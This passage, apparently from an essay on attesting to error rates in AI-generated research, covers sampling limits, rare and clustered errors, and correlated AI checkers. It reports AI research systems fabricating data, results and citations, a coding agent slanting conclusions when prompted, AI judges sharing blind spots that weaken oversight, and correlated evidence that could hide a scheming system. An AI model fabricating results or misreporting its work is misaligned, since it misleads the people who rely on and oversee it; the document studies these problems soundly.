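The instructions mattered just as much. For 12 of the papers, Miyai and colleagues also tried longer summaries, averaging about 1,500 words instead of 460. With these, Sonnet 4.6's serious errors fell from 9.8 per paper to 2.3, while Sonnet 4's fell from 8.8 to 5.8. So the newer model was slightly worse than the older one with short summaries and much better with long ones. This makes it risky to measure the effects of a new model and a new prompt separately and then combine them, because each effect can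 depend on the other.

Errors also varied by field, from 6.0 per paper in natural language processing to 10.7 in multimedia research, although these averages come from only four and five papers. Miyai and colleagues attribute the lower figure to language processing papers tending to have fewer complicated formulas and methods, which makes field and difficulty hard to separate. All of the counts also share a weakness with FabScore, because Miyai and colleagues did not measure how many errors their method missed. They did confirm that 96 per cent of a set of 97 flagged errors were real.

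New tools can also change the error rate. About a fifth of the data fabrications that Chen and colleagues found involved a wrong or non-existent dataset name, and they suspect the systems could not search the web to check the names. A search tool might remove many of these errors, but it could also introduce new ones from unreliable pages.

It can be hard to tell whether a change of field has affected the error rate. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, tested three hypotheses that Kosmos had produced in radiation biology, comparing each with results from randomly chosen genes. One hypothesis included a gene, CDO1, whose activity predicted how strongly certain other genes responded to radiation, and fewer than one random gene in 200 predicted this equally well. A second, a set of 12 genes meant to predict the return of prostate cancer, gave an uncertain result. The third was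 false, since about three-quarters of random gene sets showed at least as strong a relationship.

Nusrat and Nusrat found one success in three, compared with the original figure of 79.4 per cent, but their study can't show that Kosmos is less accurate in radiation biology. They judged whole hypotheses, which are harder to get right than single statements, and a 95 per cent interval for one success in three runs from 6 to 79 per cent. A signer working in radiation biology still can't assume that the original figure applies.

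After a change of model, prompt, tools, field or difficulty, the signer therefore can't use an old sample to estimate the error rate of a new batch unless she has a good reason to think the change doesn't matter. Correcting a spelling mistake in a prompt probably doesn't. After a larger change, the old result can still help her decide how closely to look, but it can't replace a new sample. A new sample is also likely to reveal a large rise in the error rate. If the rate had risen to 20 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 60 checks would be less than two in a million.

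She may also need a new sample even when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Tang and colleagues started FARS with nine research topics and let it explore beyond them. Of its 166 papers, 94 were on topics it found itself. The mix of subjects could therefore shift during a single run, and an error rate estimated from the first few days might not apply to the last few.

### The comparison with human research

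The error rate in human research isn't constant either, and some recent figures from mathematics suggest that it can change quickly. Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports them in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He and his colleagues asked an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity, counting an error as major if it meant a central claim needed reworking.

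The model flagged major errors in 39 of 656 papers (about 6 per cent) from January 2025 to July 2026, and in 2 of 137 papers (1.5 per cent) from August and September 2026. If the earlier rate had still applied, about eight of the later papers should have had major errors, and the chance of finding two or fewer would have been about 1 per cent. The rate of minor errors, which are simple to fix, fell from 30 to 16 per cent.

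Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably begun to run their own AI checks and fix what they found. He also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an argument that an AI helped to write. If so, part of the fall would be in the detection rate, the chance that the checker recognises an existing error, and the papers would have improved less than they seemed to. The figures can't show how much of the fall is due to each explanation.

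The 6 per cent figure is best read as the share of papers in which one model found a major error of one kind. The method finds only false theorems for which the model can produce a counterexample, so it would miss a true theorem with a faulty proof. The figure also does not cleanly measure human error, because more than a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI, and some of the earlier authors may have used it too.

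The rough AI counterpart is even harder to interpret. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of them for errors within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 14 other proofs that had needed repairs and called this normal for mathematics at this level.

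Three out of 722 is 0.4 per cent, but comparing this with Gehrunger's 6 per cent does not show that the AI made fewer errors. He and his colleagues searched every paper in their study for counterexamples, whereas a withdrawal happens only after someone finds an error and judges it serious enough. Readers could not have examined much of the release in a day. Leech and colleagues add that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

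### Whether a frozen model would be more stable

A defender of sampling could reply that AI systems are easier to hold constant than people, who get tired, hurry before deadlines, learn new methods and leave for other jobs. A developer can keep a model, its prompts and its tools unchanged, so the signer could test the system on hundreds of problems and rely on the result until something changed. No human team would tolerate that much testing.

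An AI system can behave randomly and still have a stable error rate, just as a fair die gives varying results but lands on each face about equally often in the long run. Mitchener and colleagues warn that separate runs of Kosmos may not reach the same discoveries, but repeated runs can agree very well on a narrow task. For two of the discoveries they describe, they gave the data-analysis part of the system the original dataset and asked it five times to test the claim. All five runs supported the claim in both cases. This is good evidence of consistency, although five runs could all make the same mistake.

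A system's work can change even when the system is frozen, however. Mitchener and colleagues found that the wording of the objective affected the direction of Kosmos's research, and that some preliminary runs produced different results depending on how the data was prepared. Users would still give a frozen version of Kosmos new questions and datasets, and the share of difficult synthesis statements could change from one batch to the next.

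The reply works best for routine jobs. If a frozen system extracts the same kind of measurement from the same kind of paper every week, its old and new claims may well be close to exchangeable, and it may be steadier than a group of research assistants. The reply works much less well for open-ended research, where each project is meant to differ from the last. None of the studies described here followed one frozen version over a long period, so they can't show how stable such a system would be, even in a routine job.

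On the figures from Miyai and colleagues, a signer who stayed with GPT-5 to preserve her error-rate estimate would have accepted about ten serious errors per paper when GPT-5.4 made three. It would usually be better to switch to the improved model and draw a new sample. She can plan for this if the developer tells her when the version changes, whereas a human team may become less careful over several months without anyone noticing.

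## Errors too rare for a sample to find

Drawing a new sample after every upgrade works well while errors are fairly common. But if an upgrade cuts the error rate to 1 claim in 1,000, the signer will find no errors in her 60 checks 94 per cent of the time. At 1 in 10,000, she will find none 99 per cent of the time. She can hardly ever tell from 60 checks which of the two systems she has, although one makes ten times as many errors as the other.

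### How the sample grows

The number of clean checks needed for 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below the tolerable rate is about three divided by the tolerable rate (the rule of three). The exact numbers are below, with the time they would take at 15 minutes per check.

| Tolerable rate | Clean checks needed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 15 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 75 |
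| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 7,500 |

The checks in the last row would take one person more than four years of full-time work, assuming she finds no errors. Even a good system can easily produce an error in a sample that large. If the true error rate is 1 in 10,000 and she only wants to attest that it is no more than 1 in 1,000, she has a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one error in 2,995 checks. With one error in the sample, she would need about 4,740 checks to support the same statement.

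Her hundred papers contain only 2,000 claims, fewer than the third row requires. Batch size starts to matter once the sample is a large part of the batch. To attest that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these claims are false, she has to rule out two or more false claims in the batch, which takes 1,553 clean checks. To attest that none are false, she needs 1,900 clean checks, at which point it makes sense to check the remaining 100 claims too.

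The sample size she needs depends on the error rate she attests to, not on the system's true rate. Attesting to "below 5 per cent" takes 59 clean checks whether the system is excellent or mediocre. But people usually adopt a more accurate system because they want to rely on its accuracy, so they need her to attest to a lower rate, which takes more checks. In the mathematics study that Gehrunger described in Proofs and Prompts, the share of papers with major errors fell from about 6 per cent to 1.5 per cent. Attesting to "below 6 per cent" takes 49 clean checks, and attesting to "below 1.5 per cent" takes 199.

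Growing output has the same effect. If a system writes ten times as many papers at the same error rate, it makes ten times as many errors. To keep the total constant, the signer has to lower the error rate she tolerates to a tenth and do ten times as many checks. Over that many checks, she may also become more likely to overlook an error when one finally appears.

### What each error costs

How low the tolerable rate should be depends on how much harm an error does. If *H* is the average harm from one error and *L* is the largest expected loss she will accept per claim, her tolerable rate is *L*/*H* and she needs about

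*n* = 3*H*/*L*

clean checks. An error that does ten times the harm requires ten times the sample, exactly as a tenfold lower tolerable rate does. If she accepts an expected loss of $10 per claim and an error costs $1,000 to put right, her tolerable rate is 1 in 100 and she needs 299 checks. If an error costs $1 million, the rate is 1 in 100,000 and she needs about 300,000.

A small sample is also most likely to come back clean when errors are rare, even if each one is very harmful. If one system makes a $1,000 error in 1 claim out of 100 and another makes a $1 million error in 1 out of 10,000, the second has ten times the expected loss per claim ($100 rather than $10). But 60 checks would find no errors in the second system 99 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for the first.

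OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in October 2026 because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. A random sample of 60 manuscripts would have included none of the three 77 per cent of the time.

Grading errors by severity helps, because a single error rate can mix trivial and serious ones. In Gehrunger's earlier group of 656 papers, the AI model found some kind of counterexample in 64 per cent, but only 6 per cent had major errors. In another 28 per cent, the author's meaning was clear and only the literal statement had a gap. The rest of the papers with counterexamples had minor errors. A signer could set a separate tolerable rate for each grade, but the most serious errors would need the lowest rate and therefore the largest sample.

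### Invented references in medical papers

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) measured how often biomedical papers cite papers that do not exist, an error rare enough to escape nearly any spot check. For their letter to The Lancet, *Fabricated citations*, they used software to scan 2.5 million papers, covering January 2023 to 18 February 2026, from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, 97.1 million had a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one entry in the main index of medical literature.

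For each of these, the software compared the reference's details with the entry under that number. It discarded mismatches caused by garbled formatting, and a language model screened out those that looked like shortened or misquoted titles. The software then searched four databases for the rest and counted a reference as invented if it appeared in none of them. Errors this rare call for several filters, because a checker that wrongly flagged 1 genuine reference in 1,000 would have raised about 97,000 false alarms.

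Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, or about 1 in 24,000 of the references they verified. The share of affected papers rose quickly. The last two columns of the table below use the formula for a clean sample.

| Period | Papers affected | Chance that 60 random papers include none | Papers needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 98% | 8,471 |
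| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 88% | 1,371 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 80% | 829 |

An editor could have drawn 60 papers from each of the three periods and checked every reference that carried a PubMed identifier, roughly 2,400 per period. She would still have had about a 69 per cent chance of finding nothing in any of the three samples, and so missing a tenfold rise.

The true rate of invented references is probably higher. Three reviewers checked 500 of the software's verdicts without knowing what it had decided and put its precision at 91 per cent, but nobody measured how many invented references it missed. It also skipped every reference without a PubMed identifier, so it could have missed invented papers, which have no identifier of their own.

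*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this restriction. It tracks the share of references that match no known work, and treats any rise above the level before language models were widely used as an estimate of the share that were invented. In a random tenth of recent PubMed Central papers, the excess had reached 0.27 per cent of references by August 2025, about 1 in 370. That is many times the rate Topaz and colleagues found. Even at that rate, a random sample of 60 references would contain no invented ones 85 per cent of the time.

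Invented references are mostly scattered across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of PubMed Central papers with a tenth or fewer of their references unmatched had risen by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched had risen by only 0.018 points. Ordinary review doesn't reliably remove invented references. When the researchers followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals, 85 per cent of the invented references survived into the published version.

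These findings do not establish that AI caused each case. Practical Neurology reports that the Lancet letter said its analysis could not determine the cause. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) lists two other possible contributors to the increase: changes in which journals the archive covers, and more activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people were core authors of 11 papers that together contained 15 invented references.

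The steepest rise in unmatched references began in mid-2024, about when papers written with the new AI tools would have started to appear. Zhao and colleagues also found more unmatched references in arXiv papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use. AI is therefore a likely cause of much of the increase, but we can't tell from this evidence where any particular reference came from.

Experts disagree on how much harm these references do. Two former medical journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue that any paper with an invented reference should be retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz would retract only where the references are central to the conclusions, and thinks a correction may be enough when a paper has one or two incidental ones. Of the affected papers, 91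 per cent had only one or two invented references, though in one paper on urinary surgery 18 of 30 appeared to be invented.

The research-ethics scholar Mohammad Hosseini called the audit "simplistic" because it did not separate references that serve as data from those that give background. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* makes the same distinction. The distinction matters most for review articles, because their evidence is other people's papers. CIDRAP reports that the rate of invented references was 57 per cent higher in review articles than in other articles.

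Hosseini's objection makes the sampling problem worse, because serious cases are rarer than cases in general. Of the 2.5 million papers, 246 had three or more invented references, which is about 1 in 10,000. A checker would have to sample about 30,000 papers to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such paper.

### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with aircraft controls, which are commonly required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours of flight. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets this requirement. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Running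 a thousand copies side by side would still take 340 years.

Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program. It is feasible to test whether a version fails only once in 10,000 runs, and if two such versions fail independently, they will fail together only once in 100 million runs. Butler and Finelli replied that engineers would also have to show that the versions fail independently. Because joint failures would be so rare, showing this would take as long as testing the whole system directly.

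Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who has no initial opinion about a system and sees it run for some time without failing should give roughly even odds that it will run that long again without failing. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, they would first have to see a billion hours without failure. By the same reasoning, the signer's 60 clean checks gave her roughly even odds that the next 60 would also be clean.

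These arguments apply to research too, although few of its readers need an error rate as low as one in a billion. A computer can run a software test unattended, perhaps millions of times, whereas tracing a scientific claim to its source often takes an expert. Research therefore reaches the practical limit of testing much sooner, somewhere around 1 error in 1,000 if a signer can make a few thousand checks.

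### Adding other evidence to the sample

A signer does not have to rely on testing alone. An auditor who trusts a company's controls can accept a weaker result from her sample, and a signer might likewise know something about how an AI system works. With Bayesian statistics, the signer can combine this knowledge with testing by starting with a probability based on her other evidence and updating it with the results of her checks.

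Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo developed a cautious version of this in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (2013). It starts from the probability that a system is free of a certain kind of fault, and assumes the most pessimistic failure rate if it is not. Suppose a script copies every number in a paper from a results file, and after reading the script the signer is 90 per cent sure that it cannot copy a number wrongly. If she then checks 60 numbers and finds them all correct, the chance that the next 60 will also be correct is at least 97 per cent, whereas from the sample alone she could claim only 50 per cent.

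Most of that confidence comes from reading the script. If she asks about an enormous number of future copies instead of the next 60, the guaranteed probability falls back towards 90 per cent and the sample adds almost nothing, because the script might have a fault too rare to show up in 60 checks.

A clean sample also does little to help a reviewer choose between two low error rates. If she thinks it equally likely that a system errs once in 1,000 claims or once in 10,000, 60 clean checks raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50 to 51 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including experience with similar systems and formal proof. They objected that a person can be extremely confident after a modest test only if she was nearly as confident before it.

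The method is still useful if the earlier evidence is good. It should cover the version of the system and the kind of work she is signing for, and she should set her starting probability before she looks at the sample, so that she doesn't count a clean result twice. A developer's assurance that the system rarely errs would be a poor reason to start at 90 per cent. She should also state her starting probability in the attestation, so that a reader who would have started at 50 per cent can work out what probability he would reach from the same checks.

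### What small samples do well

Small samples are much better at showing that a batch is bad than at showing that it is good. If a developer advertises an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the signer needs about 3,000 clean checks to confirm it. But two errors in her first 60 checks would be enough to doubt it seriously, because a result that bad would occur less than 0.2 per cent of the time at the advertised rate.

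A signer needs to check only a handful of papers to recognise a very poor batch. Carnegie Mellon University researchers, working with US national laboratories, found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). If she drew five of these papers at random, she would find at least three defective ones 97 per cent of the time. In a batch where 5 per cent of papers were defective, she would find three or more only about 0.1 per cent of the time. A morning's sampling could therefore save her from planning a much larger review of work she would not sign.

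A few checks can also cast doubt on an audit. In November 2026 Casey Handmer, a physicist and entrepreneur, announced that an AI audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 "major errors" in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) explains that most of the 50,000 papers in the audit received only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and leftover chatbot text, which turned up very little. The 872 errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 added later.

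Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, asked his colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, about a few of the errors the audit reported in papers Torrey knew. The first concerned a 2015 paper on how the chemical composition of galaxies changes over time. According to the audit, the paper's simulations agreed with observations only because the authors had mixed different ways of calibrating the measurements. Torrey thought "simulations match observations" was perhaps a generous description, but that the evidence supported it and it was not an error. He added that the audit's own correction relied heavily on a single calibration, which researchers in the field generally avoid because each calibration is known to be uncertain.

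Durrett concludes that many of the 872 "errors" are the AI's own mistakes. Torrey's comments undermine the claim that all 872 are major errors, since one clear counterexample is enough for that. They can't show what share of the list is wrong, because he looked at a judgement sample of papers he already knew. He may have been unusually good at spotting false alarms in those papers, or the AI may have done unusually badly on them. Handmer does not appear to have replied publicly by early December 2026.

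A small random sample could settle much of the dispute. If astrophysicists drew 50 of the 872 entries at random and judged 20 to be false alarms, the 95 per cent interval for the share of false alarms would run from about 28 to 54 per cent, or about 240 to 470 entries. That would discredit the headline number but leave several hundred entries that deserved a closer look.

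## Errors that share a cause

The formula for a clean sample treats each check as independent, but errors often come in groups. If the signer finds that one number in a paper is wrong, she has reason to suspect the number next to it. If a fault in the AI system caused the error, papers she has never opened may contain similar errors.

People use "correlated" for at least four problems, which affect a sample differently. Errors may cluster in the same papers. One flaw may affect many batches. The checker may have the same blind spots as the system that did the work. And individually sound findings may all depend on one assumption that could be false.

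### Errors that gather in the same papers

The signer's original sample was 60 claims drawn at random from a list of 2,000, so her limit of 4.9 per cent holds whether the false claims are spread over every paper or concentrated in five. But the 60 claims would come from about 46 papers, and she would have to learn new code and data for each one. Checking all 20 claims in each of three papers would be much quicker.

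If she picked the three papers at random, her estimate of the error rate would still be unbiased, but it would be far less precise. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of claims she checks in each paper, and *r* is the correlation between claims in the same paper. *r* is 0 if an error in one claim makes errors in the others no more or less likely, and 1 if the claims in a paper are always right or wrong together. Dividing the total number of checks by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent claims that would be equally informative to check. With *m* = 20 and *r* = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so her 60 checks are about as informative as checking six independent claims.

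| Correlation *r* | Independent claims that three whole papers are worth | Rough upper limit on the error rate if all 60 claims are right | Whole papers needed to equal 60 independent claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 20.7 | 13% | 9 |
| 0.2 | 12.5 | 21% | 15 |
| 0.5 | 5.7 | 41% | 32 |
| 1 | 3 | 63% | 60 |

Checking longer papers would not help much. If errors within a paper have a correlation of 0.5, checking all its claims gives no more information than checking two independent claims, however many claims the paper contains.

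Fabrications cluster strongly in AI-written papers. In their FabScore study, Chen and colleagues examined 1,271 claims in 30 papers by AI Scientist, about 42 per paper, and judged just under 14 per cent to be fabrications. If the fabrications had been independent, a paper with 42 claims would have had only about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing none, and nearly all 30 papers should have contained at least one. Only 13 (43 per cent) did, with an average of about 14 each. Differences in the number of claims can't explain this, because even a paper with ten claims would have had only a 22 per cent chance of containing no fabrications.

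If the papers were of roughly equal length, these figures imply a correlation of about 0.2 or more between claims in the same paper, so 42 claims from one paper would provide less information than five independent claims. Fabrication was even closer to all or nothing in MLR-Agent's papers, where the 15 affected papers averaged 18 fabricated claims, as many claims as a typical MLR-Agent paper contained. FARS had only five or six fabrications in three papers, too few to show whether they cluster.

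A single fault in the code can easily produce this pattern. In the conference paper with the made-up success rate, for example, any other figure calculated by the same script would be wrong too.

Clustering also has advantages. Because of it, 17 of the 30 AI Scientist papers had no detected fabrication; if errors were independent, almost every paper would have had at least one. The signer can also use clustering to decide where to look next. If a share *p* of all claims are false and she finds a false one, the chance that another claim in the same paper is false is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 14 per cent and *r* at 0.2, that is about 31 per cent, so she should check the rest of the paper.

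### One flaw in many batches

A flaw in a model, a bug in a shared tool or a sentence in a widely copied prompt can also cause errors in many papers.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent, Claude Code, test 20 separate times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. With neutral instructions, 10 per cent of the runs concluded that it does. When one sentence in the instructions told the agent to select results that supported the hypothesis, 90 per cent reached that conclusion. The estimates hardly changed. The agent had mostly left out the rule for turning its estimates into a conclusion. If that sentence were in a laboratory's standard prompt, it would slant the conclusions of every report, and a signer who checked only the numbers would find nothing wrong.

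Suppose 50 laboratories each sign for one batch, and each batch has a 2 per cent chance of being seriously wrong, so that on average one batch will be. If the batches go wrong independently, the chance that ten or more are bad is less than one in ten million. If all 50 laboratories use the same model, and the only danger is a flaw in that model that affects every batch, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 50 are bad. Each laboratory runs the same risk in both cases, but a funder who relies on all 50 signatures is far more likely to face many bad batches at once when the laboratories share a model.

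The signer's sample still works for her own batch. If the flaw made 10 per cent of her claims false and she could recognise the errors, she would find at least one in 60 checks 99.8 per cent of the time. But she would be wrong to treat other clean batches as separate reassurance, since fifty clean batches in chemistry are little evidence about a flaw that appears only in biology.

A shared flaw can be easier to find than scattered errors if signers share their findings. If it affects 1 claim in 1,000 in every batch, one signer making 60 checks has a 6 per cent chance of seeing it, while the chance that at least one of twenty such signers sees it is 70 per cent. Once somebody understands the cause, everyone can search for it directly. In the October release of mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI traced one sign error and could tell from it that three manuscripts had to be removed.

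### A checker with the same blind spots

A signer who is short of time could have a second AI system do her checking. But if that system tends to go wrong on the same claims as the system that wrote them, it will report no errors even when her sample contains some. Drawing more claims won't help, because this is a nonsampling risk, which the auditors' planning formula assumes is zero.

Engineers relied on a similar idea when they had separate teams write versions of the same program and took a majority vote among the versions. The vote hides one team's errors only if the other teams don't share them. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version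 had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, while the published statistics imply about 126 such cases if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, yet several made the same mistakes. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student remembered only one of these. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others for everyone. Supporters of the voting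 method criticized the result, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of these critics had misdescribed what they did. The original paper said only that voting may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Language models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from another, Helm. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent for the models and 13 per cent for random choice.

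Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably favour them too. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, that model overrated those weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

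Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if they are unrelated, so the researchers measured agreement beyond what chance would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

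The result is 0 for unrelated models and 1 for models that always agree. Their version also accounts for which wrong answers each model is more likely to give, and by how much.

Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more like itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the stronger models were both more accurate and more like the judges, but a weaker link remained for every judge after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not show that it caused the higher marks.

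A checker with a different design might make different mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation, against three ordinary language models. All five judged the same 5,003 items, for example by grading essays and chatbot replies on particular criteria, and the researchers compared their verdicts with human ones. They then picked out 84 mistakes about which each decision model had been especially confident, and examined the three language models' 252 verdicts on the same items.

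For a decision model called Jev, 96.0 per cent of these verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with the 50.3 per cent expected if errors were independent. For the other model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5 and 47.9 per cent. The expected rates already allow for a harsh judge, because they are based on how often it gave the same wrong grade to comparable items. However, most of Jev's confident mistakes were on items where the human raters had disagreed, so some of them may have been reasonable readings. Grading an essay is also very different from checking a physics result.

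The design effect can turn this overlap into a number of votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding for each pair whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so their votes were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 51 pairs, where independent judges would have been on fewer than one. Even when they were unanimous, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators only 90.9 per cent of the time.

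For the signer, this makes a second checker less valuable than it seems. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors independently, 1 per cent will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, about 4.5 per cent will. Methods that estimate the number of missed errors from the overlap between two checkers can be wrong for the same reason.

Choosing a checker from a different company helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, the errors of judges from the same model family had an average correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among the programs. Voting among five programs gave 44 per cent of the improvement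 in reliability expected if they had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model had written all five. Changing the programming language or the prompt made much less difference than changing the model.

A checker can also miss errors that it would have recognised if it had looked in the right place. AI reviewers missed most of the fabrications that FabScore found in conference papers, but this is weak evidence of a shared blind spot because the reviewers had mostly not examined the code. Of the 49 reviews that did catch a fabrication, about 31 relied on contradictions within the paper and only two on a mismatch between the paper and its code. A checker that ran the code could have done better even if it used the same model.

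### Sound findings that rest on one assumption

Research can also mislead even when every individual result is sound. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues this about alignment research, which tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of this research, and people or agents combine the results into a single estimate of how likely the next AI system is to be scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective.

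In one example, an agent produces ten papers, each with some evidence that the next system is not scheming. All ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, and if that theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten could be invalid. A reader who treats the papers as independent would then think scheming is very unlikely when its true probability is much higher.

Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, but the effect could be large. Suppose the reader starts with even odds, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers would multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and leave about a 0.1 per cent chance of scheming. Now suppose that after reading the papers he still thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers tell him nothing. The chance of scheming is then

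0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

This is about a hundred times higher. An eleventh paper that relied on the same theory would barely change the figure, but one good test of the theory could change it a lot.

The signer could trace every claim in the ten papers, find no errors, and truthfully attest that fewer than 5 per cent of the claims are false. Her attestation could still mislead a reader who treats the papers as independent evidence, because that mistake is made when combining the papers and does not appear in any of them.

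Bowkis and colleagues list three sources of this kind of correlation. Agents may share weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), training data and training methods. Human reviewers may share biases. Pieces of research may share methods, assumptions and concepts. Some of these links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are not.

Comparing the papers two at a time may miss some links, because a group can be connected even when no two of its members are. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match. The result of one coin doesn't help you predict the other, or whether they match, but any two of these facts determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If a new AI system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would become doubtful at once.

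One response would be to rely on a few important papers, which leaves less to combine. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an agent chooses the papers, the reader has to trust its choice.

Their example is a severe case. A wrong theory doesn't always make a result worthless, and ten papers on one question will often use several methods. Alignment research can also learn unusually little from failure. In most fields, later experiments eventually expose a false assumption, but a mistaken safety estimate could lead someone to release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

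### Whether AI research is more correlated than human research

Human scientists share assumptions too. Most physicists in the nineteenth century believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and no sample of their measurements, however carefully checked, would have shown that it didn't exist. Shared assumptions are a particular problem for AI research only if it has more of them than human research does. Bowkis and colleagues say that shared weights, data and training may make AI research more correlated, which is plausible but needs evidence.

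AI agents can use varied methods and still have a bias in common. In the closest comparison from science, Alizadeh and colleagues gave agents an immigration question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. With neutral instructions, 20 runs of Codex chose methods about as varied as those of 20 of the human teams, and 20 runs of Claude Code tried nearly three times as many versions of the analysis. The agents' estimates were mostly close to the human ones. But on one outcome, a scale combining several survey questions, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction. Alizadeh and colleagues think this may be because the agents built the scale from a more uniform set of questions.

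Other comparisons find somewhat less variety among agents.

- *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reports that AI analysts disagree about as much as human teams, but leave some of the methods that people use unexplored.
- *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) compared analyses of whether football players with darker skin receive more red cards. Of the human analyses, 76 per cent said yes, against 86 per cent of the agents'. The agents' conclusions fell into two tight clusters, while the human ones were more evenly spread.
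- *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) measured how different research ideas in the same area were from each other. The average was 7.5 per cent lower for AI ideas than for human papers, and combining different models or agent systems did not fully close the gap.

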